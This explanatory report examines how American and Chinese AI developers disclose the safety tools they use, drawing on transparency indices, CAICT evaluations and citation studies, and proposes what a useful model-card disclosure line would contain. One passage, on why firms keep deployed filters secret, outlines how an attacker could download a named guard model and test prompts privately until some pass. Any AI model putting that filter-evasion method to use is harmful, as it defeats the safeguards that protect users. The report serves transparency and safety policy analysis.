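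The second index is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that focuses on large-scale risks from technology. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. The table shows the most relevant parts of both indices. The percentages are shares of the available points, with five points each for risks and mitigations.

| Company | Country | Risks disclosed, 2025 | Mitigations disclosed, 2025 | Risk assessment grade, 2026 | Information sharing grade, 2026 |
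|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 60% | 80% | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | United States | 60% | 80% | C+ | B− |
| Google | United States | 20% | 40% | C+ | B− |
| Meta | United States | 20% | 0% | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | United States | 0% | 0% | D− | D |
| Z.ai | China | Not scored | Not scored | F | D |
| Alibaba | China | 0% | 0% | F | D |
| DeepSeek | China | 20% | 20% | F | D− |
| Mistral | France | 0% | 20% | F | D− |

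The leading American companies disclose more than the Chinese ones, but American companies differ just as much from one another. The nine American companies in the 2025 index averaged 38% on risks, compared with 10% for Alibaba and DeepSeek. However, DeepSeek matched Google and Meta on risks, and xAI did no better than Alibaba.

Participation affects the information available to the indices. None of the seven companies that submitted reports for the 2025 index was Chinese, so Wan and colleagues themselves searched for public information about Alibaba and DeepSeek. Z.ai was the only Chinese company to answer the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey. The institute called Z.ai more transparent than its Chinese peers, but noted that Alibaba disclosed more than its peers about its models' tendency towards misaligned behaviour.

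A company that discloses little may still have a fairly safe model. The Future of Life Institute also grades companies on "current harms", using outside benchmarks such as Stanford's HELM and evidence on matters such as privacy and military use. Alibaba and Z.ai each received a C− in this category, ahead of Meta's D− and xAI's F, although both Chinese companies had failed on risk assessment, which depends more on companies' own testing and their work with outside testers.

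A company can score zero in an index even if it ran tests. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, which explains the company's scores in the 2025 index, gives DeepSeek no point for risk evaluation. DeepSeek had to publish results at the same time as R1 to earn the point, so its later results could not have counted.

Average scores in the transparency index fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, partly because Wan and colleagues made the index harder. They introduced 55 new indicators and left only nine unchanged. Some companies also withdrew information they had previously disclosed.

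### Why high scores may not reveal the tools

A company can score well on transparency without naming any safety tools. One indicator in the 2025 index covers the five largest public datasets used in training, by volume. Safety datasets are usually small, so a company that trained on BeaverTails could fully satisfy this indicator without mentioning that dataset. Another indicator covers the models the flagship derives from, but not a guard model that filtered its training data or a judge model that scored its answers.

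Long documents can also leave out which safety tools a developer used. American developers describe new models in technical reports and in "system cards", which cover a model's tests and safeguards and can run to hundreds of pages. A reader may learn that a classifier removed unsafe text but not which one, as with NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek says it uses filters to remove hate speech, pornography and violence from its raw training data. Stanford CRFM gave it points for disclosing the method and its purpose, but none for explaining how the filters work. DeepSeek may have built the filters itself or adapted Chinese or Western tools.

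When a developer is not known to have used a foreign tool, there are at least three possible explanations besides its use of a domestic one:

| What happened | What the public sees | What could settle the matter |
|---|---|---|
| The developer did not test the model | Usually nothing | A statement that it ran no tests |
| It tested the model privately | Nothing, or a general claim about testing | An audit, a government record or a later report |
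| It used a tool without naming it | A score, or a reference to "a classifier" | The tool's name and version |

SemiAnalysis's 813 releases without disclosure may include all three. Companies could have tested some of the models privately, as China Economic Review points out. This is especially likely for models behind public chatbots in China, because the technical document TC260-003 calls for safety tests. But those tests must cover Chinese political rules, so many probably use Chinese material. Private testing is therefore more common than private use of Western tools.

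### CAICT's anonymised tests

Much testing can take place outside developers' own reports. For example, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, launched an AI safety benchmark in April 2024 and works with a Chinese industry alliance to recruit companies. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of political scientist Jeffrey Ding's newsletter ChinAI, describes some of the results.

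In July 2025, CAICT published safety evaluations of 15 models used for programming: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu's GLM family and two from DeepSeek. It classified one model's risk as "controllable", three as low, nine as medium and two as high. But CAICT anonymised most of the results, so readers can't tell how each model did.

Anonymous results can also be hard to interpret. CAICT reported that a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 produced harmful content at a rate 200% higher when testers tried to provoke it. This means the rate tripled, but it could have risen from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%. Without the model's name, outsiders can't repeat the test.

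CAICT does name some models. In a joint test with Ant Group, it found that 6% of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning processes involved sensitive categories. This result does not show that DeepSeek adopted a safety tool, because CAICT and Ant ran the test, and it does not show that they used a Western tool.

Outside researchers can also overlook published tests. In an earlier issue of ChinAI, *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, Ding noted that CAICT's benchmark updates seemed to be shrinking. The first version covered subjects such as power-seeking by models, while the May 2025 update reported only hallucinations, or false statements by a model. He later found the evaluations of programming models and corrected himself.

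Wan and colleagues searched for public information about Alibaba both by hand and with an AI agent. The agent found information that the human team had missed on 16 of the 100 indicators, and the team found information that the agent had missed on another 16. SemiAnalysis's researchers may likewise have missed published results for some of their 813 releases.

Testing by Chinese institutions is growing. CAICT invited companies to register their models for tests in June and July as part of its 2026 round, after which it would issue certificates and publicise results. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that Chinese authorities had also begun to build a state-led safety benchmark. More models may therefore have test results, but a certificate would reveal little about uptake unless it named the tools the company itself had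 used.

### Why developers stay silent

Companies rarely explain why they do not name the safety tools they use. Most of the documented reasons are for withholding other kinds of information, so applying them to safety tools involves some guesswork.

| Possible reason | What is documented | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Anthropic and Google have cited security when withholding other information | That they or others withhold the names of safety tools for this reason |
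| Legal exposure | Wan and colleagues suggest that reporting risks could lead to lawsuits | That companies have decided to stay silent because of this |
| Competition | Wan and colleagues suggest it as a reason for secrecy about computing resources | That it also applies to safety tools |
| Regulatory filing | China's rules for advanced AI rely heavily on reports to the government | That companies therefore publish less |
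| Time and relevance | Companies gave these reasons for not joining the 2025 index | That they also explain missing details in model cards |

Companies have a stronger security reason to keep their deployed filters secret than their tests. If a company revealed which open guard model it used, an attacker could download the same model, try thousands of prompts on it in private, and send the company only those that passed. Naming a public benchmark carries less risk, because attackers can already read its questions.

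Anthropic and Google are among eight companies that disclosed how they protect their model weights from theft. Wan and colleagues argue that this level of disclosure does little or no harm to security.

Legal exposure is harder to judge, because publishing results could help or hurt a company in court. According to Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, China's Supreme People's Court uses a fault-based approach for generative AI software, meaning that a provider is liable for harm only if it was at fault. A published test with poor results could help a victim show that the company knew about a danger, but a record of careful testing could help the company show that it had met its duty of care.

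Copyright and licence terms add another legal risk to disclosing datasets. Wan and colleagues note that copyright lawsuits discourage American companies from describing their training data. A company that had trained a commercial model on a dataset with a non-commercial licence, such as BeaverTails, would also have a reason not to mention it. Companies could therefore leave "trained with" uptake undisclosed more often than "tested with" uptake.

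Competition is a less convincing reason to hide the use of an open tool, since rivals can download it too. A company may want to protect how it combines several tools, the examples it used for fine-tuning, or the score at which its filter blocks a message, but it could name the tools without revealing these details.

Companies that report to regulators may see public disclosure as unnecessary. ChinAI cites an interview in which the legal scholar Zhang Linghan said that China's rules for frontier AI don't require regular red teaming and depend mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and "timely reporting to the government". A company may therefore give officials information about its tests that it leaves out of its model cards.

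Companies gave more ordinary reasons for staying out of the transparency index. One said its team was too busy, another that this kind of transparency did not suit a company with business customers, and a third that it was not really an AI developer. Wan and colleagues do not identify these companies, but Microsoft, NVIDIA and Baidu were among those that declined, while Zhipu did not reply. Engineers may leave out a tool's name simply because nobody has asked for it.

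### What a useful disclosure line would contain

A developer could make its use of a safety tool traceable in a line or two of its model card. The line would need five pieces of information, shown here with an invented example:

| Element | What it should state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | The name of the benchmark, kit, dataset or model | HarmBench, all 400 text behaviours |
| Version | The release, judge and important settings | First release, original judge, answers of up to 512 tokens |
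| Purpose | What the developer used it for, and at what stage | Testing the final chat model before release, without an outside filter |
| Threshold | The score that would have led to a change or delay | An attack success rate above 5% |
| Result | The score and the number of items behind it | 3%, or 12 of 400 |

The level of uptake depends on what the tool was used for. "We used WildGuard" could mean that a developer compared its own guard model with WildGuard, used WildGuard as a judge, filtered training data with it or ran it in a product. Readers also need to know the version, because different versions of Llama Guard can produce very different success rates for the same answers.

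A full disclosure would include two kinds of threshold where they apply. The first is the point at which a classifier flags a text, such as strict or loose mode in Qwen3Guard. The second is the test result that would make a developer retrain or withhold a model. Without the second, readers cannot tell whether the test influenced the release.

The sample answers in Stanford CRFM's scoring guide are a useful start. In one, a fictional company reports separate HarmBench success rates for five risks, including 0.10 for cybersecurity and 0.12 for biological weapons. In another, the company gives the rates before and after safety training, which lowered the cybersecurity rate from 0.56 to 0.10. Both answers include the tool, the measure and the results, but neither includes the version, judge or settings, so a company could earn the points for both answers without making its scores comparable with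 anyone else's.

Under DeepSeek's December 2026 policy, future model cards must list the risks evaluated, which would partly explain why a safety tool was used but might not name the tool. A developer could disclose the missing information about a guard model used in training in one sentence, such as "We removed the 2% of training answers that Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B labelled unsafe in strict mode." A company that considered the name of a deployed filter too sensitive to publish could give it to an independent auditor, who could confirm the filter's country of origin without identifying it.

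Developers could also state what they did not do. The transparency index already rewards some of these statements. For instance, a company gets a point for disclosing that no outsider tested its model before release. If a model card said "We did not run separate safety tests on this version", readers could distinguish an untested model from one its developer had tested privately.

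## What do citations show about the flow of safety research?

Chinese papers cite American research far more readily than American papers cite Chinese research, but the best evidence for this covers science in general. No study appears to have measured how often American and Chinese papers on AI safety cite each other. Citations are also weak evidence of uptake, because researchers cite tools they have never run and companies run tools without publishing papers.

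### How researchers measure a citation flow

Researchers first assign each paper to a country based on its authors' listed institutions, not their nationalities. They also need a rule for papers with authors in two countries. Under whole counting, such a paper counts once for each country, as Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026) explains. Under fractional counting, it counts as half a paper for each.

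Countries that publish more also attract more citations, so researchers compare the observed number of citations with an expected number. The simplest version assumes that authors cite each country in proportion to its output:

expected citations from A to B = all citations made by A × B's share of papers

If the ratio of observed to expected citations is above 1, A cites B more than expected from B's output.

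Suppose a field has 1,000 papers, of which 500 are American, 300 are Chinese and 200 come from elsewhere. The American papers cite work in the field 12,000 times and the Chinese papers 6,000 times.

| Citations | Expected | Observed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese papers to Chinese papers | 6,000 × 0.3 = 1,800 | 2,340 | 1.30 |
| Chinese papers to American papers | 6,000 × 0.5 = 3,000 | 3,300 | 1.10 |
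| American papers to American papers | 12,000 × 0.5 = 6,000 | 8,400 | 1.40 |
| American papers to Chinese papers | 12,000 × 0.3 = 3,600 | 1,800 | 0.50 |

Chinese and American authors both favour work from their own country. Chinese authors also cite American papers slightly more often than expected, while American authors cite Chinese papers only half as often as expected.

How joint papers are counted can change this result. Suppose some of the Chinese papers have American co-authors, and these papers made 1,000 of the 6,000 citations, including 800 to American work. Without them, 2,500 of the remaining 5,000 citations went to American work. This is the expected half, so the apparent preference for American research disappears. If joint papers count at half weight, the ratio is 2,900 ÷ 2,750, or 1.05.

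### Citations in science as a whole

*Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, April 2026) is the most detailed recent measurement. It analysed 39.35 million journal articles from 2000 to 2022, drawn from OpenAlex, an open database of publications, and covering 3,794 cities in 95 countries. The team removed self-citations and fitted its model to the top 10% of cities, which account for most citations.

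The team compared cities because the effect of distance can look like national bias. Its model predicts the number of citations from city *i* to city *j* as

λ = α *f*(*t*) *n*<sub>i</sub> *n*<sub>j</sub> θ<sub>j</sub> *C* ÷ *d*<sup>β</sup>

- α sets the overall citation rate.
- *f*(*t*) allows for the time between the two papers.
- *n*<sub>i</sub> and *n*<sub>j</sub> are the cities' numbers of papers.
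- θ<sub>j</sub> is the cited city's general tendency to attract citations, through quality or reputation.
- *d* is the distance between the cities, and β sets how much it matters.
- *C* is the citing country's preference for the cited country.

*C* is similar to the ratio in the invented example, but it is adjusted for distance and reputation, so a high value for the United States doesn't just reflect the fame of a few American universities. *C* is also relative to the citing country's average preference, so it shows which countries a nation favours, but not how much foreign work it cites overall.

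Wu and colleagues found that American and Chinese researchers both strongly preferred to cite work from their own country. Chinese papers had a far stronger tendency to cite American work than American papers had to cite Chinese work, which was almost no tendency at all. This pattern held across disciplines. Other countries' preference for citing Chinese work also stayed negative overall, although it improved over the period.

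Distance does not explain the imbalance. Doubling the distance between two cities reduced expected citations by only about 1%, since β never rose above about 0.02. It reduced collaboration by 23% in 2000 (β = 0.37) and 28% in 2022 (β = 0.48). The team suggests that the dominance of English, established academic habits, research evaluation and geopolitics may explain the imbalance in citations, but did not test these causes.

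These results are a poor guide to AI safety tools. The study covers every science from medicine to physics. It includes only journal articles, but AI researchers publish much of their work at conferences. Its data end in 2022, before Llama Guard, HarmBench or BeaverTails existed.

### Citations and co-authorship in AI

A second study, *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026), covers only AI. It used almost 2 million AI papers from 1990 to 2021, plus papers up to 2023 that cited them. For each year, it compared the real citations with 500 random networks in which countries kept roughly their real numbers of citations and partners. The United States and China cited each other less than they did in the random networks, and the gap grew between 2000 and 2021 even though the raw number of citations rose.

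Gallo and colleagues added citations in both directions together, so their total can be low even when the flow in one direction is strong. Their result therefore need not conflict with the finding that Chinese authors favour American work. In the invented example, the two countries cite each other 5,100 times, compared with an expected 6,600. The combined ratio is only 0.77, although Chinese papers cite American ones more than expected.

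Co-authorship was also below the predicted level, but it is common in absolute terms. Researchers in the two countries wrote more than 46,000 AI papers together in a decade, more than any other pair of countries, according to The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025). WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI Than You Think* reports that 141 of 5,290 papers at the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had authors at both American and Chinese institutions. That is 2.7%, down from 3.0% (134 of 4,497) a year earlier.

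Researchers disagree about how far politics has reduced this cooperation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 1.4 million AI publications and described how international collaboration peaked from 2017 to 2021, followed by "strategic bifurcation". Wagner (2026), in *The Securitization of Science*, found that the share of China's papers with foreign co-authors fell in every field after 2018, but least in subjects with military uses, including computer science. A lower share does not mean fewer joint papers, because China's purely domestic output grew faster. Wagner also counted partners from all countries, not just the United States.

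### What the studies of AI safety measure

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology has produced the main counts of AI safety papers by country. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, searched groups of papers linked by citations. The centre's data project, the Emerging Technology Observatory, provides newer figures for 2019 to 2024 in *AI safety*.

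Three other publications cover parts of the field. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examines co-authorship between safety and ethics specialists. *Whose fairness?* (2026) analyses research on bias, and Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counts Chinese papers on risks from the most advanced models.

| Study | What it counts as safety research | Sample | American and Chinese figures |
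|---|---|---|---|
| Toner and Acharya | Technical work on robustness, interpretability and teaching models what people want | 15,197 papers in eight groups | United States ahead in robustness; China much further behind in interpretability |
| Emerging Technology Observatory | Work on making AI systems function as intended, with few harmful side effects | English-language articles, 2019–2024 | 11,829 American, 6,772 Chinese |
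| Roytburg and Miller | Papers that match safety or ethics keywords and pass a check by a language model | 6,442 conference papers, 2020–2025 | None |
| *Whose fairness?* | Bias in AI | 692 papers | 389 American; China among the lowest in median citations |
| *The State of AI Safety in China* | Frontier risks, such as biological misuse and power-seeking | Six months to spring 2024 | Nearly 15 Chinese papers a month |

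Neither these studies nor the wider literature reports how often American and Chinese safety papers cite each other. For example, *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares five subfields of AI, but safety is not one of them.

The choice of definition can change the measured size of the field several-fold. The Emerging Technology Observatory's Chinese total averages about 94 articles a month, over six times Concordia AI's figure, although the periods differ. The Observatory's definition, set out in *How we define AI safety tools*, includes explainability, bias and user training. It is less likely to include papers that emphasise better benchmark scores, so it may exclude some guard-model papers, which often consist largely of F1 comparisons.

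The Observatory's figures are the closest evidence of how much attention each country's safety work receives. The table combines them with the Emerging Technology Observatory's totals for AI as a whole. The percentages in the fifth and last rows are calculated from the counts.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Safety articles, 2019–2024 | 11,829 | 6,772 |
| Growth in safety articles | 66% | 365% |
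| Citations per safety article | 48.1 | 35.5 |
| Top-cited safety articles | 1,643 | 916 |
| Top-cited share of the country's safety articles | 13.9% | 13.5% |
| All AI articles | 261,681 | 459,932 |
| Safety articles as a share of all AI articles | 4.5% | 1.5% |

Chinese safety articles have about a quarter fewer citations on average, but many of them are newer and have had less time to collect citations. *Still a drop in the bucket*, an earlier analysis by the Emerging Technology Observatory, defined the top-cited group as the most-cited 10% of articles from each year, which corrects for age. Chinese articles do almost as well as American ones on this measure. But the figures do not show who cited the Chinese articles. If most of the citations came from other Chinese papers, they would be little evidence of American interest.

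The estimates also change between editions. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI safety research* reported that American authors contributed to 58% of top-cited safety articles from 2017 to 2022. The figure was 44% in the next edition and 30% in the latest. Successive editions share five of their six years, so changes in the database or classifier probably account for part of the fall.

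A researcher could use the same data to study citation flows. Chinese authors contributed to 12% of the Observatory's safety articles and American authors to 21%. If authors cited safety papers in proportion to each country's output, about 12% of the safety citations in American safety papers would go to Chinese work, and about 21% of those in Chinese safety papers would go to American work. The researcher could compare these expected shares with the actual ones, after removing articles with no known country.

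### Citing a tool and using it

Citation counts don't show whether a paper documents training on a dataset. Microsoft's Phi-3 and Phi-4 reports would each add one American citation to BeaverTails, but only the Phi-3 report documents training on it.

A company can use a tool without citing it. OVHcloud, for example, announced its Qwen3Guard service in an article for customers rather than a research paper. NVIDIA did not name the classifier it used to filter safety training data, so even a complete citation database could not show which one it was.

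Researchers could estimate actual use more accurately by reading the citing papers. Suppose 1,000 Chinese papers cite HarmBench, and a researcher reads a random sample of 100 and finds that 30 ran it. The 95% confidence interval is about 21% to 40%, or 210 to 400 papers. The researcher could then sort the sampled papers by level of uptake. JailbreakEval similarly recorded which judges jailbreak studies used.

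WIRED's study of NeurIPS papers also looked at model use. *Chinese open-source AI draws U.S. demand* (The Deep View, 2026) reports that Meta's Llama models were key to more than 100 papers from Chinese institutions, and that more than 60 papers by American authors used Alibaba's Qwen models. These are general-purpose models, not safety tools, but the counts show a substantial flow of technology in both directions. The counts are not adjusted for how many papers each country presented, so they do not show which country relies more on the other's models.

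*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety and reliability work than any major American university in its sample. Many of these citations may be for findings or methods, which other researchers can use without downloading a tool.

Patents offer some evidence about companies that publish few papers. *AI Patents in the United States and China* (2026) finds that Chinese AI patents have stronger citation links to American AI patents than other Chinese patents do. That comparison covers only citations from China to the United States and does not single out safety. As with papers, a patent can also cite an earlier invention that the applicant never used.

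### What the databases miss

The Observatory's safety figures leave out articles published only in Chinese, which can make American authors seem more interested in Chinese work than they are. If the invented field had another 300 papers in Chinese, China's share of all papers would rise from 30% to 46%. The expected number of American citations to Chinese work would rise from 3,600 to about 5,540, and the ratio would fall from 0.50 to 0.33. However, many American authors could not read the extra papers, so the lower ratio would partly measure a language barrier.

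In a preliminary analysis, Wagner found that Chinese computer scientists used fewer security-related words in the titles and abstracts of English-language papers after 2018, while such words became more common worldwide. If they also avoided terms such as "attack" or "misuse", a keyword search could miss some of their safety papers.

Many safety tools first appear in preprints (papers released before peer review) or in company reports. Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints, partly to avoid counting a paper twice if a conference later accepted it. That choice is reasonable for a study of academic communities, but it would leave out documents such as Moonshot's report on Kimi K2, which contains some of the clearest evidence of corporate use.

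Citations also take time to accumulate, so Wagner, writing in 2026, treated citation figures for 2023 to 2025 with caution. The Observatory's safety figures end in 2024, a year before Alibaba released Qwen3Guard, so they cannot show whether American researchers have since cited Chinese guard models more often.

Classifying papers by institution also hides the movement of people. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* examined where leading AI researchers trained and work. Nearly 60% of the 10,280 NeurIPS authors it tracked earned their first degrees in China, and 69% of those graduates still worked there, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026). About 18% of the whole group had therefore studied in China and worked elsewhere. For every 30 Chinese AI researchers in the United States in 2025, only one researcher had moved the other way, according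 to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026).

These databases count a Chinese-born researcher at Stanford as American. This is right for asking whether an American institution uses a Chinese tool, but it can make American interest in Chinese work look more widespread than it is. If the researcher cites former classmates in Beijing, the database records an American citation to Chinese work, even if few other Americans have read it.

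Evidence on how moving between countries affects researchers is mixed. Wu and colleagues followed 8,179 scientists who had changed countries once and found that their collaborations shifted sharply to the new country, while their citation patterns changed much less. In AI, *China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* reports that scientists who moved between the two countries kept collaborating frequently with people in the country they had left. A study could test how much these ties matter in safety research by comparing how often American papers with and without Chinese-trained authors cite Chinese safety work.
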